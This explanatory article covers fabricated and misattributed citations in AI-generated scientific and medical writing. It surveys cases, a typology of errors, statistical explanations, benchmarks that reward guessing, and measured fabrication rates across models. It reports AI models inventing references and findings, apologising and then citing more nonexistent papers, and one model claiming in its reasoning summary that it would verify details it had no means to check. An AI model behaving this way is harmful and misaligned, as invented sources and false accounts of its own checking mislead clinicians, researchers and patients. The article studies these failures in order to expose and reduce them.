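# False citations and misleading claims in AI-generated scientific and biomedical text

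## How language models write science and where the text can fail

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next from the words so far. Researchers and clinicians now use these models to draft and polish papers, summarise studies and answer medical questions. The prose is usually fluent, but some of it cites papers that do not exist, or cites real papers for claims they do not contain. It can also claim more than the data support, or report a result that nobody obtained.

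Maxim Topaz, who develops AI applications for healthcare at Columbia University's School of Nursing, used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that such tools invent sources, so he checked the citations himself, as he told the Chinese reporter 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*. He still missed a reference to a non-existent source that the chatbot had added, and the journal's editor queried it. A writer who asks a chatbot only to improve the prose has little reason to expect new references. “If this is happening to me, an AI expert, what happens to other people?” Topaz asked Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. He then led an audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found a non-existent reference in about one of every 277 papers from the first weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows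 fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

### What a reference is for

A citation ties a claim to the evidence for it. If a paper states that a drug lowers blood pressure and cites a trial, a reader can find the trial, see who took the drug and for how long, and judge whether the claim is fair. To help the reader find it, the reference gives the trial's authors, title, journal, year, volume and pages, and in biomedicine usually one or two permanent identifiers. A DOI (digital object identifier) identifies a publication in any field, and a PMID is the number of its record in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

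An early medical report on ChatGPT shows how convincing a false reference can look. Alkaissi and McFarlane (2023), in *Artificial Hallucinations in ChatGPT*, asked the chatbot how homocysteine, an amino acid, causes osteoporosis, and then asked for sources. It gave five references, but none of the titles existed and every PMID belonged to an unrelated paper. The table compares one of these references with the real record for its PMID.

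| Part | Reference from ChatGPT | Real record with that PMID |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Kallajoki and others | Grubb and five others |
| Title | Homocysteine and bone metabolism | Use of titanium staples during upper tract laparoscopic reconstructive surgery: initial experience |
| Journal | Osteoporosis International | Journal of Urology |
| Date | October 2002 | October 2002 |
| Volume and pages | 13(10), 822–7 | 168(4 Pt 1), 1366–9 |
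| DOI | none given | 10.1097/01.ju.0000025337.09758.3c |
| PMID | 12352394 | 12352394 |

Nothing in the left-hand column looks wrong by itself. The journal is real and suits the topic, and the volume and page numbers have the right form. When Alkaissi and McFarlane asked for more recent sources, ChatGPT returned the same list with new publication years, again with PMIDs that belonged to other papers.

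False references are easier to count than most errors in AI-generated text because anyone can look a reference up. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes science as arguably the best case for finding and removing invented information, because it has indexes, citation norms and layers of editorial review. If false references still get into scientific papers, fields with weaker records are probably no better at keeping them out.

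### Writing from memory and writing with retrieval

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* (Snoswell and Burgess, 2022) compares this to a word-guessing game. The comparison describes the output fairly but understates the complexity of the model's internal computation. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that when researchers traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, they found that it chose a rhyme before starting the line that would end with it. Even so, no step in the basic procedure checks whether the finished sentence is true.

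How much that matters depends on the kind of fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) contrasts spelling, which follows regular patterns that a model can learn, with a person's birthday, which follows none. A PMID, the number that identifies a paper in PubMed, is much more like a birthday, because knowing what the paper is about does not help anyone work out the number.

Where a model gets its facts makes a large difference. A model writing from memory looks nothing up and uses only its weights, the numerical values adjusted during training. With retrieval, software searches a database or the web and gives the model the documents it finds, either before or while the model writes. A chatbot's "search the web" function works this way. A model can also abstain, which means outputting "I don't know" instead of a guess.

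Retrieval mainly helps ensure that cited works exist, since a reference copied from a database record points to a real work. That work may still not support the sentence that cites it. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, gives the example of Google's AI Overview, which in February 2025 presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. For scientific text, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends that software fetch references from bibliographic databases and that each source then be checked against the precise claim attached to it.

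### Galactica and the first ChatGPT reports

The public first saw the problem on a large scale in November 2022, when Meta released Galactica, a language model for science. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) trained it on 106 billion tokens, most of them from 48 million papers. They hoped that such a model would write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles, and eventually replace search engines as the way people find scientific literature. They acknowledged a strong case for retrieval but chose to test how well a model could do using only the knowledge stored in its weights.

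Citations were central to the design. The developers put special markers around each reference in the training text, so that a user could later type a sentence, add the opening marker and let the model fill in the source. On 1,869 passages from papers held out of training, the largest version supplied the original reference 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best of three search systems. Taylor and colleagues took this as evidence that models could overtake search as a way to navigate the literature. But a wrong answer could be either another real paper or a nonexistent title, and the score does not distinguish between them. The team had noticed that identifying papers by title gave better predictions than using codes, but also made the smaller versions more likely to invent references.

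Meta put a demonstration of Galactica online and took it down after three days. Snoswell and Burgess found that it used the vocabulary of their fields correctly but got details wrong, such as by mixing up related algorithms. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, got citations to papers that did not exist. The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) reported his prediction that researchers would be cited for papers they never wrote and that other papers would then copy those citations. The first part of his prediction has come true. In November 2025 a paper in a pharmaceutical sciences journal cited the journalist Ivan Oransky for an article he had not written, according to *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference to article* (2025) from Retraction Watch, which Oransky co-founded.

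Meta defended Galactica by saying that people had mistaken a research project for a product. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, likened the model to a driving assistant, which leaves the driver responsible. A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of AI research, told VentureBeat (*What Meta learned from Galactica*, 2023) that Galactica had hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. That may well be true, but it would not have saved the demonstration. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* concludes that training on more scientific text can make a model more fluent in the language of science without making each statement more reliable.

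ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, two weeks after the demonstration closed, and reports of false references began almost at once. The AI Incident Database's *ChatGPT produces made-up nonexistent references* (2022) records one from a user who had wanted sources on the mathematics of lists. In January 2023, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *ChatGPT Cites Economics Papers That Do Not Exist* (2023), a group of economics bloggers told the chatbot that two papers it had cited did not exist. Its reply contained an apology, a promise to use only existing papers, and citations to two more that did not exist. In MSK Library's *ChatGPT and Fake Citations*, librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, describe a rise in requests to find cancer studies that turned out to be invented. These early models generated text without looking up sources. By September 2025 OpenAI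 was reporting far fewer hallucinations from its GPT-5 model, but said they still occurred.

### Five kinds of failure

"Hallucination" became the common name for these errors. Shao uses it for plausible output that contains fabricated or inaccurate information. In *ChatGPT*, Emsley (2023), writing as editor of the journal *Schizophrenia*, preferred "fabrications and falsifications", terms that research-misconduct rules also use. Both labels are too broad for anyone looking for the errors, because a cited paper that doesn't exist and an exaggerated finding require different checks.

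An imaginary drug, velorin, helps to separate the cases. Suppose that one real trial gave velorin to 212 adults with type 2 diabetes for twelve weeks and measured only their blood pressure, which fell by 4 mmHg more than on placebo.

| Failure | Invented example | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference: the work does not exist | The text cites “Lindqvist and Okafor, *Velorin and stroke in older adults*, 2021”. Nobody wrote such a paper. | A database search |
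| Corrupted reference: the work is real, the details are wrong | The text cites the velorin trial with the wrong year and the PMID of a paper on knee surgery. | Comparing each detail with the database record |
| Real source that does not support the sentence | “Velorin prevents strokes”, followed by a correct reference to the trial. | Reading the trial beside the sentence |
| Overstated finding | “Velorin lowers blood pressure”, with no word about diabetes, twelve weeks or the size of the fall. | A reader who understands whom the trial studied and how |
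| Invented result | A manuscript reports a fall of 6 mmHg in 80 patients at a second hospital. Nobody treated or measured them. | The data and records behind the number |

An existence check tests whether a reference matches a real bibliographic record, to catch fabricated and corrupted references. It has to compare more than one detail, because a lookup of PMID 12352394 alone would find a record for the false homocysteine reference. Comparing other details, such as the authors, title and journal, would reveal the mismatch. The librarians at Memorial Sloan Kettering searched PubMed and Google Scholar, then tried the DOIs, then checked the contents of the journal issues. An unmatched reference may still be a real work, either cited with a shortened title or not covered by the database.

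Corrupted references are the milder fault, since a patient reader can often still find the work. Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content*, give an example with the right authors, title and journal but the wrong year, volume, pages and PMID. Human authors have always made such errors, and the same team cites earlier studies that found errors in 4% to 48% of references in the peer-reviewed literature. Topaz told 林 that the old mistakes nearly always concerned an article that existed. The new references name real and well-known researchers, fit the topic and carry believable dates, but the articles don't exist.

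To find out whether a source supports a sentence, a person or a program has to compare the two. This is called a support check, and no database can replace it. Overstatement is even harder to detect, because the sentence may be partly true and leaving out a qualification may look like good style. "Velorin lowers blood pressure" is a generic, a statement about a whole class with no quantity attached. Overgeneralisation is claiming more than the study's sample, conditions or data allow. Spin, a related fault, makes a result look more favourable than the data show, and it also occurs in published papers. Snoswell and Burgess point out that the articles a scientific model learns from already lean towards certainty and positive results, so some of the overstatement may be learned from human authors.

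When a language model invents a result, a checker may have nothing to look up. In *Did ChatGPT Just Lie To Me?*, Davis (2023) describes asking ChatGPT in January 2023 whether tweets increase citations to scientific articles, a subject he had studied since graduate school. ChatGPT described a study by the American Association for the Advancement of Science in which tweeted articles gained 9% more citations. Davis searched for the study for twenty minutes without finding it, then wrote to an editor at *Science*, the association's journal, who had not heard of it either. When he asked ChatGPT for the source, it withdrew the claim. A reader who did not know the field would have had no reason to question an exact figure attributed to a respected institution.

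A single passage can contain both false references and a false explanation, as the homocysteine answer did. Most of its separate statements were correct. Homocysteine disturbs the balance between the cells that build bone and the cells that break it down, and a lack of vitamin K weakens bone by leaving a protein called osteocalcin incomplete. ChatGPT joined the two into a single mechanism, although homocysteine plays no part in completing osteocalcin, and cited the five false references as support. A reader could have caught the references by checking whether they existed, but would have needed to know bone metabolism to catch the false mechanism.

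### Where the text is used, and why medicine raises the stakes

Topaz's commentary covers the most familiar setting, in which a researcher writes a manuscript with a chatbot's help. Researchers often don't declare that help. Bove reports that one American medical journal identified AI-generated text in 36% of its papers, while 9% of authors had disclosed any. Topaz considers literature reviews more vulnerable to error because their reference lists are long and because researchers turn to AI most often to summarise many papers. Bove also cites an American Medical Association report that more than 80% of physicians use AI professionally, for work such as summarising research and preparing clinical documentation. Models also answer clinical questions directly and transcribe consultations. Shao notes that OpenAI's transcription system Whisper inserted invented content into records of medical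 conversations. AI scientist systems automate the most, using sets of AI agents to plan a study, run the analysis and write the paper with little human work, so there may be no one who remembers what the experiment showed.

Most people who act on medical research never see the original study. Doctors follow guidelines, which rest on systematic reviews, which gather trials. If one of the underlying studies is fictional, Topaz told Bove, “the whole structure inherits it”. But he told 林 that his team did not follow any patients and so cannot say how much harm false references have done.

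## Why a model invents a reference

In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked three popular chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of the researchers. None searched the web. The table compares their answers with the real dissertation.

| Source | Title | University | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2002 |
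| DeepSeek R1 | Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning | Harvard | 2005 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games | MIT | 2007 |
| Real dissertation | Probabilistic and On-line Methods in Machine Learning | Carnegie Mellon | 2001 |

All three invented titles are plausible for a machine learning specialist, and every year given is within six years of the correct one. ChatGPT also named the right university. The models came closest on details with few likely answers and failed on the title, where many answers would have sounded right.

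### Which parts a model can work out

A model writing from memory builds a reference as it builds any other text, one likely token after another. The false homocysteine reference that ChatGPT gave Alkaissi and McFarlane is an example. The conversation was already about homocysteine and osteoporosis. Few journals specialise in bone disease, so *Osteoporosis International* was a likely choice, and any surname found among medical authors would be plausible. The year had to fall within the last few decades. The year largely determines the volume number, since most journals start a new volume each January, and in a monthly journal the October issue is number 10, as in the false reference. Each part makes the next more predictable, so the parts agree even if they don't come from a real paper.

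Titles depend more on what the model has memorised. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports from earlier studies that when a model cites a real work, it gets the title right most often and the DOI least often, and that volume and page numbers are unreliable in every model. Each paper that cites a famous study repeats its title, so the training text may contain that title thousands of times. When the model has no such study to recall, the most likely title just describes the subject, as "Homocysteine and bone metabolism" does. In Rao and Callison-Burch's own tests, author, title and venue tended to be wrong together because the output described a different work. Other errors affected a single field, such as a page number.

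A DOI is part pattern and part arbitrary string. The PMID in the homocysteine reference belongs to a urology paper with the DOI 10.1097/01.ju.0000025337.09758.3c. Many papers from the same publisher share the prefix 10.1097, and "ju" stands for the *Journal of Urology*, so a model can learn both from other references. The rest can't be worked out from anything about the paper, so a model that hasn't memorised it has to make some of it up.

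A model has even less information for predicting a PMID. PubMed numbers its records from 1 upwards, so an invented PMID often belongs to a real paper on another subject. Polygnotus (2026), in *Why is "Trypsin-sensitive photosynthetic activities…" cited in "List of tallest buildings…"?*, found such numbers in Wikipedia articles and blamed ChatGPT, saying it had learned that good articles contain PMID links but not what the links are for. In an article about a fish, the link led to a 1975 paper on the sedative lorazepam and sexual disorders.

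### From a PubMed ID to a false title

In July 2026 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) retracted a commentary, published in September 2025, on lymphoid tissue in the membranes around the ageing brain. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that the commentary's two authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn a list of PubMed IDs into formatted references and had not checked the result. Most of the commentary's more than ten references appear in no public database. One figure was also AI-generated, which broke the journal's rules.

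The request would be clerical work for software connected to PubMed. A model without the database has only the digits and the surrounding text, and nothing about 12352394, the PMID in the homocysteine case, points to titanium staples or surgery. In a commentary about the ageing brain, the most likely title to follow an ID is one about the ageing brain. Such a false reference fits the manuscript, so an author who glances down the list has little reason to question it. The false titles suggest that Copilot did not retrieve the records.

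Naming a paper from its PMID may be especially hard for a model because reference lists print the PMID after the title, so the model mostly learns to go from title to number. Berglund and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A", and OpenAI's preprint includes this "reversal curse" among the proposed causes of hallucination. A model that could give the PMID of a well-known paper might therefore fail to name the paper from its PMID.

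李 and 梅 quote Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, complaining to the news site STAT that people now prompt a chatbot on instinct and drop the resulting citations into their papers. The PNAS authors were careless in a narrower way, since they presumably had the IDs of real papers and only wanted the citations formatted.

### Facts that appear once in the training text

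Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave a statistical explanation for such errors in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024). They extended it with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 OpenAI preprint. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published the argument in *Nature* in 2026, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. It concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which developers then adjust in post-training to make it more useful and accurate.

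If a set of reference lists has 1,000 entries, and 200 of them name a paper that appears nowhere else in the set, the share seen once, which the preprint calls the singleton rate, is 20%. When many papers appear only once, many others are probably missing from the set. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses the singleton rate to estimate the share of further entries that will name a paper not in the set, which here is about 20%.

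Suppose someone asks a base model for the PMID of one of the missing papers. The model has learned from reference lists that a number nearly always follows, so it produces one. It has no information about which number is correct, so its answer is almost certainly wrong. The share of wrong answers is therefore at least roughly the share of facts seen once. In Kalai and colleagues' example, if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, which the training text repeats many times.

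Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate in an easier task, sorting true statements from false ones. In this task, true statements are mixed with an equal number of random false ones, and a statement is accepted as true if the model gives it a probability above a fixed threshold. When facts follow no pattern, the model cannot sort the ones it has never seen, so it will also write false ones.

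In full, the preprint's bound for facts without a pattern is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share seen once, N is the number of training examples, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays, E is 364, and the second term lowers the bound by about half a percentage point. For PMIDs, E is in the tens of millions, so the second term is close to zero. The third term lowers the bound by about 12 percentage points with a million training examples and by half a point with a billion.

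The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which they forecast a 70% chance of rain. For a base model, δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to its more confident answers and how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large gap could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

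The bound assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of the other answers, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that the training text contains no errors and that people ask questions in the same proportions as the training text does. A PMID fits these assumptions better than a title does, because the paper's subject makes some of the title's words predictable. Kalai and colleagues expect real training text, with its mistakes and its many ways of stating a fact, to produce more errors than the bound requires. Under the same assumptions, they describe a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the share of questions that appear only once in the training text, so the bound could not be much higher.

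Abstention and retrieval may still help. The bound applies to calibrated base models, and post-training can change how often a model abstains. The preprint describes a program that answers from a fixed database of questions, does sums with a calculator and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This program never hallucinates, and the bound doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated in the sense above, abstaining far more often than the training text does. The bound also doesn't apply if software retrieves a paper's PubMed record and adds it to the model's input, because it then no longer matters how often the training text mentioned the paper.

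### Much-cited papers are easier to recall

If accuracy depends on how often a reference appears in the training text, models should do better on famous papers than on obscure ones, because each citation repeats the reference. Niimi (2025), as summarised by Rao and Callison-Burch, found that accuracy rises with the logarithm of a paper's citation count, so going from 10 citations to 100 helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. This fits the statistical argument, although citation counts are only a rough measure of repetition in the training text.

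Rao and Callison-Burch built a larger test from 931 papers in medicine, artificial intelligence, materials science and quantum computing. One group was the most-cited papers of 2010 to 2022, with a median of 3,567 citations in medicine and 500 in quantum computing. A second group had hardly any citations, and a third was from 2025 and 2026. The researchers gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each paper's title and author and asked for the complete reference, with web search switched on. Accuracy across the parts of the reference was 27.7 percentage points lower for the recent papers than for the popular ones. The researchers conclude that the models relied heavily on memory even when they could search the web.

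That conclusion is plausible, but the gap has two causes. Recent papers have few citations, and search engines may not have indexed them yet. GPT-5's accuracy on artificial intelligence papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those published in 2026. Memory cannot explain that fall because the model's training data stopped in October 2024, and Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the fall to indexing. The older papers with few citations are a fairer comparison with the popular ones.

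The share of generated references that existed also varied by research field in a large study by Algaba and colleagues, described in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026). Uneven coverage in the training text could explain this, but so could other factors, including how well the databases used for checking cover each field. Recall can also vary with reasoning effort. When Mobini and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort, without any retrieval, the share of references they could verify rose from 78.3% to 84.8%.

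Repetition can also mislead a model that has the right facts. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) describe a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and ask whether this is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. A model may still answer Einstein, because so much text links his name with relativity. They tested eight configurations of models from four developers on 2,925 such questions, each about two similar scientists. Error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%, and many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the deciding facts separately. The study did not test references, but a similar bias towards the best-known name could, along with missing facts, help explain why false references so often credit prominent researchers.

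### Tests that reward guessing

Post-training should teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. In an OpenAI preprint, Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, so a guess with even a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Developers choose training methods and models partly by such scores.

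On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly.

To discourage guessing, Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points per error. (The preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) Under ordinary grading, a model that is 50% confident gains half a point on average by guessing. With the penalty, it loses one point on average, because it gains half a point from right answers and loses one and a half from wrong ones. Abstaining scores 0 in both cases. The table gives the average value of a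 guess at other penalties and confidence levels.

| Answer only if more than | Penalty per error | Guess at 50% confidence | Guess at 80% confidence | Guess at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% confident (ordinary grading) | 0 | +0.5 | +0.8 | +0.95 |
| 50% confident | 1 | 0 | +0.6 | +0.9 |
| 75% confident | 3 | −1 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| 90% confident | 9 | −4 | −1 | +0.5 |

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since overtaken by newer models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, so a developer who judged it by accuracy would have dropped it. When the question stated the penalty for a wrong answer, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. Without the safeguard, all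 four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, which is worse than if they had never answered.

This is good evidence that the grading favours guessing. It is weaker evidence that grading is the main reason models still guess, because the experiment changed the questions but not how the models were trained.

Some benchmarks already penalise wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including health, science and law. Its net score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each error. When the testing company Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. The company's current page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Claude Fable 5.2 first with a score of 67 on a revised set of questions.

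The page also gives a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. The rest are partial answers and abstentions. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, at 4%. Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right, and its net score of 67 implies that it gets about 12% wrong, so its hallucination rate is about 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding). Its lead comes from how many questions it gets right, while the Gemini models are much more likely to abstain. The net score still rewards guessing when a model is more than 50% confident, which is a low bar for a medical reference.

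A low hallucination rate doesn't require a large model. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, ranks third on the list at 8%. A model that refused every question would score 0%, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. None of the questions ask for references, so the figures don't measure how often models give false ones.

### Whether such errors are inherent

Many writers have concluded that language models will always hallucinate. *Scientific American* ran an article in 2024 headlined "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". Rao and Callison-Burch hold that errors in references come from generation itself, and that the only reliable cure is to stop language models from composing bibliographic details at all. The pessimistic view also has theoretical support. OpenAI's preprint cites proofs that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training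 data must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

Kalai and colleagues reject the word "inherent" and treat hallucination as a by-product of how developers train and grade models. OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable because a model can abstain when uncertain. The company sells language models and has an interest in that conclusion, but the low rates on AA-Omniscience support it, since they show that some existing models seldom give a wrong answer when they don't know the right one. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that some questions have no answer anyone could find, and that under ordinary grading a model with web search still gains from guessing when the search finds no answer.

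Both sides accept that a model trained only to imitate text will invent details it has not memorised. They disagree about whether to fix the model or work around it. The proofs about range matter for a model that has to write new sentences, but a reference should never be new. Software can copy it from a database, and a model that finds no record can leave the reference out.

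## How often models produce false references when asked

Researchers measure how often a model gives false references by asking it for text with sources and then looking up every source. The rates they report range from close to zero to more than half. Newer models generally do better, but the rates also depend on what the researchers asked for and what they counted as false.

### Two tests of ChatGPT in April 2023

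For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) asked two versions of ChatGPT for short literature reviews in the first week of April 2023. The 42 topics were typical of those that first-year students at American universities write about, such as the health effects of e-cigarettes, the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. In each prompt, they told the chatbot to act as an academic researcher and write roughly 2,000 words with at least five scholarly sources. GPT-3.5, the free version, listed 222 works, and GPT-4, which required a subscription, listed 414.

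Walters and Wilder searched Google Scholar, PubMed, library catalogues and publishers' websites for each work the models cited. Before calling an article fabricated, they also looked through the journal issue in which it should have appeared. They counted a work as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched the reference, even if the journal was wrong. By this rule, GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. But both versions fabricated 70% of the few book chapters they cited.

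Walters and Wilder found at least one substantive error in 43% of GPT-3.5's references to real works and 24% of GPT-4's, most often in the year, volume or page numbers. Overall, about 74% of GPT-3.5's references and 38% of GPT-4's were either fabricated or contained such an error. Only one of the 84 reviews, written by GPT-3.5, included a note that its bibliography entries were samples and “not meant to represent actual sources”.

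On 12 April 2023, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to write 30 short medical papers for a general audience, one each on prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities in ten medical fields. The prompt required at least three references from Medline, the database that makes up most of PubMed, each with its PMID. Of the 115 references GPT-3.5 gave, 47% were fabricated, another 46% cited real papers but contained errors, and only eight were entirely correct.

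The two teams found similar rates of fabrication in GPT-3.5, but very different rates of error in references to real works. In Walters and Wilder's test, 43% of these references had an error, compared with 87% in the medical test by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. PMIDs probably explain part of the difference. Walters and Wilder did not ask for them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues did, and 93% were wrong. They suggest that the references might have been more accurate overall without that requirement.

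Walters and Wilder compiled six early tests of ChatGPT, including the one by Bhattacharyya and colleagues. The share of fabricated references ranged from 17% to 94%, though the highest figure came from a geography test with only 18 references. Across all six tests, ChatGPT fabricated 51% of 732 references.

### The same prompts in 2026

In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) sent Walters and Wilder's prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated references, though some other models still did. The experiment was one of 50 in which the two Stanford researchers checked whether widely cited findings about language models still held. Their panel of 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, included both small models and the strongest ones.

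For each finding, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with a model's release date. They called a finding "expired" if the line's value on 30 September 2026 was a fifth or less of the effect in the original study. The finding that ChatGPT fabricates references was one of 22 that had expired.

The finding could count as "expired" while fabricated references were still common. A fifth of the original 55% is 11%, so the trend line could still be at one fabricated reference in nine, and individual models could be well above it. The strongest models do much better. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post about the study, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the rate for current frontier models is at or approaching zero. He adds that any rate above zero is too high.

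Because the prompts stayed the same, this is the best available evidence of improvement over time. But the prompts were fairly easy, because Walters and Wilder chose broad topics and avoided specialised scientific ones. Medical researchers usually need references on narrower topics. Queen and Zou list hallucinations in niche domains among 17 findings that have weakened but still hold.

### GPT-5.5 at low and high reasoning effort

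Mobini and colleagues used more specialised material in the largest 2026 test with a published rate for a named model. They took 1,000 papers from leading journals, published between 1999 and 2021, gave GPT-5.5 each paper's title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for 20 relevant references. They gave the model no access to search and did not tell it that the references had to be real.

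The team ran every request twice between July and September 2026, once at low and once at high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much computation the model spends working through a problem before it answers. The two runs produced 39,986 references, too many to check by hand, so the team used an automated check of whether they existed.

A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, first split each reference into its parts. Software then searched OpenAlex, Crossref, Semantic Scholar and the preprint server arXiv, one after another, for similar records. It scored title similarity and author similarity from 0 to 1 and gave each reference one of three labels.

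| Label | Title similarity | Author similarity | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | At least 0.90 | At least 0.50, with the same surname for the first author | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible | Above 0.80 | Above 0.40 | 9.3% | 8.5% |
| Unresolved | No record close enough for either label | No record close enough for either label | 12.4% | 6.8% |

A reference can be unresolved even if the work it cites exists. For example, the real record behind ChatGPT's false homocysteine reference is titled "Use of titanium staples during upper tract laparoscopic reconstructive surgery: initial experience". If a model left out "initial experience", the title would score about 0.89, and the software would label the reference possible instead of verified. If the model shortened the title to "Titanium staples in laparoscopic surgery", the reference would be unresolved, though a reader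 could still find the paper. A reference to a book or report missing from all four databases would also be unresolved.

The software found a candidate record for nearly every unresolved reference, but this is not evidence that the works exist, because a title search usually returns something. The share of fabricated references is therefore unknown. If every reference without the "verified" label were fabricated, the share would be 22% at low effort and 15% at high effort, but the true figures are almost certainly lower.

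A reference labeled verified can also contain errors, because the label depends only on the title and authors. In a separate comparison that included years and identifiers, 61.5% of all references fully matched the closest record at low effort and 71.7% at high effort.

Mobini and colleagues could not establish why more effort helped. GPT-5.5's summaries of its reasoning were longer at high effort and included more mentions of checking. But at either setting, papers with more cautious summaries did not have better reference lists. At high effort, the summaries for the papers with the worst lists averaged 3.20 on a five-point scale of caution, and those for the papers with the best lists averaged 3.18. In one summary, the model wrote “I'll verify the titles and page numbers”, although it had no database to check them against.

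Another possible explanation is that with more effort the model chose better-known papers, which are easier to recall and to match. That would still help people who want real references, but less so if they are looking for obscure ones.

### Specialist medical questions

In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) studied a much narrower field, neurocritical care, which is the intensive care of patients with conditions such as severe strokes, prolonged seizures and brain injuries. On 10 March 2026 they gave GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 ten topics each and asked for exactly ten papers per topic, all from 2020 or later. They switched off search and told the models not to fabricate anything. Two specialists then checked all 300 references without knowing which model had produced each one.

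Grok-4 fabricated 50 of its 100 references, GPT-5.3 fabricated 27 and DeepSeek-V3 fabricated 8. When the specialists also counted smaller errors, such as a wrong page number, 73% of Grok-4's references were faulty, as were 69% of GPT-5.3's and 23% of DeepSeek-V3's.

The ranking is less certain than it looks, because each model answered each question only once. Grok-4 gave ten correct references out of ten on raised pressure inside the skull but fabricated nine of ten on brain damage after a burst aneurysm. With results this uneven, the gap between Grok-4 and GPT-5.3 could be due to chance, but DeepSeek-V3's lead over both was statistically significant.

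The fabrication rate varied widely by topic. Across the three models, 2 of 30 references on blood pressure after a brain haemorrhage were fabricated, compared with 15 of 30 on monitoring the brain with several instruments at once. Blood pressure treatment has been studied in famous trials with thousands of patients. Seifi and Seyfi note that this kind of brain monitoring has no large randomised trials, and suggest this may explain the difference. Their explanation fits the evidence that models recall much-cited papers more easily. However, they had not planned the comparison in advance, and each topic had few references.

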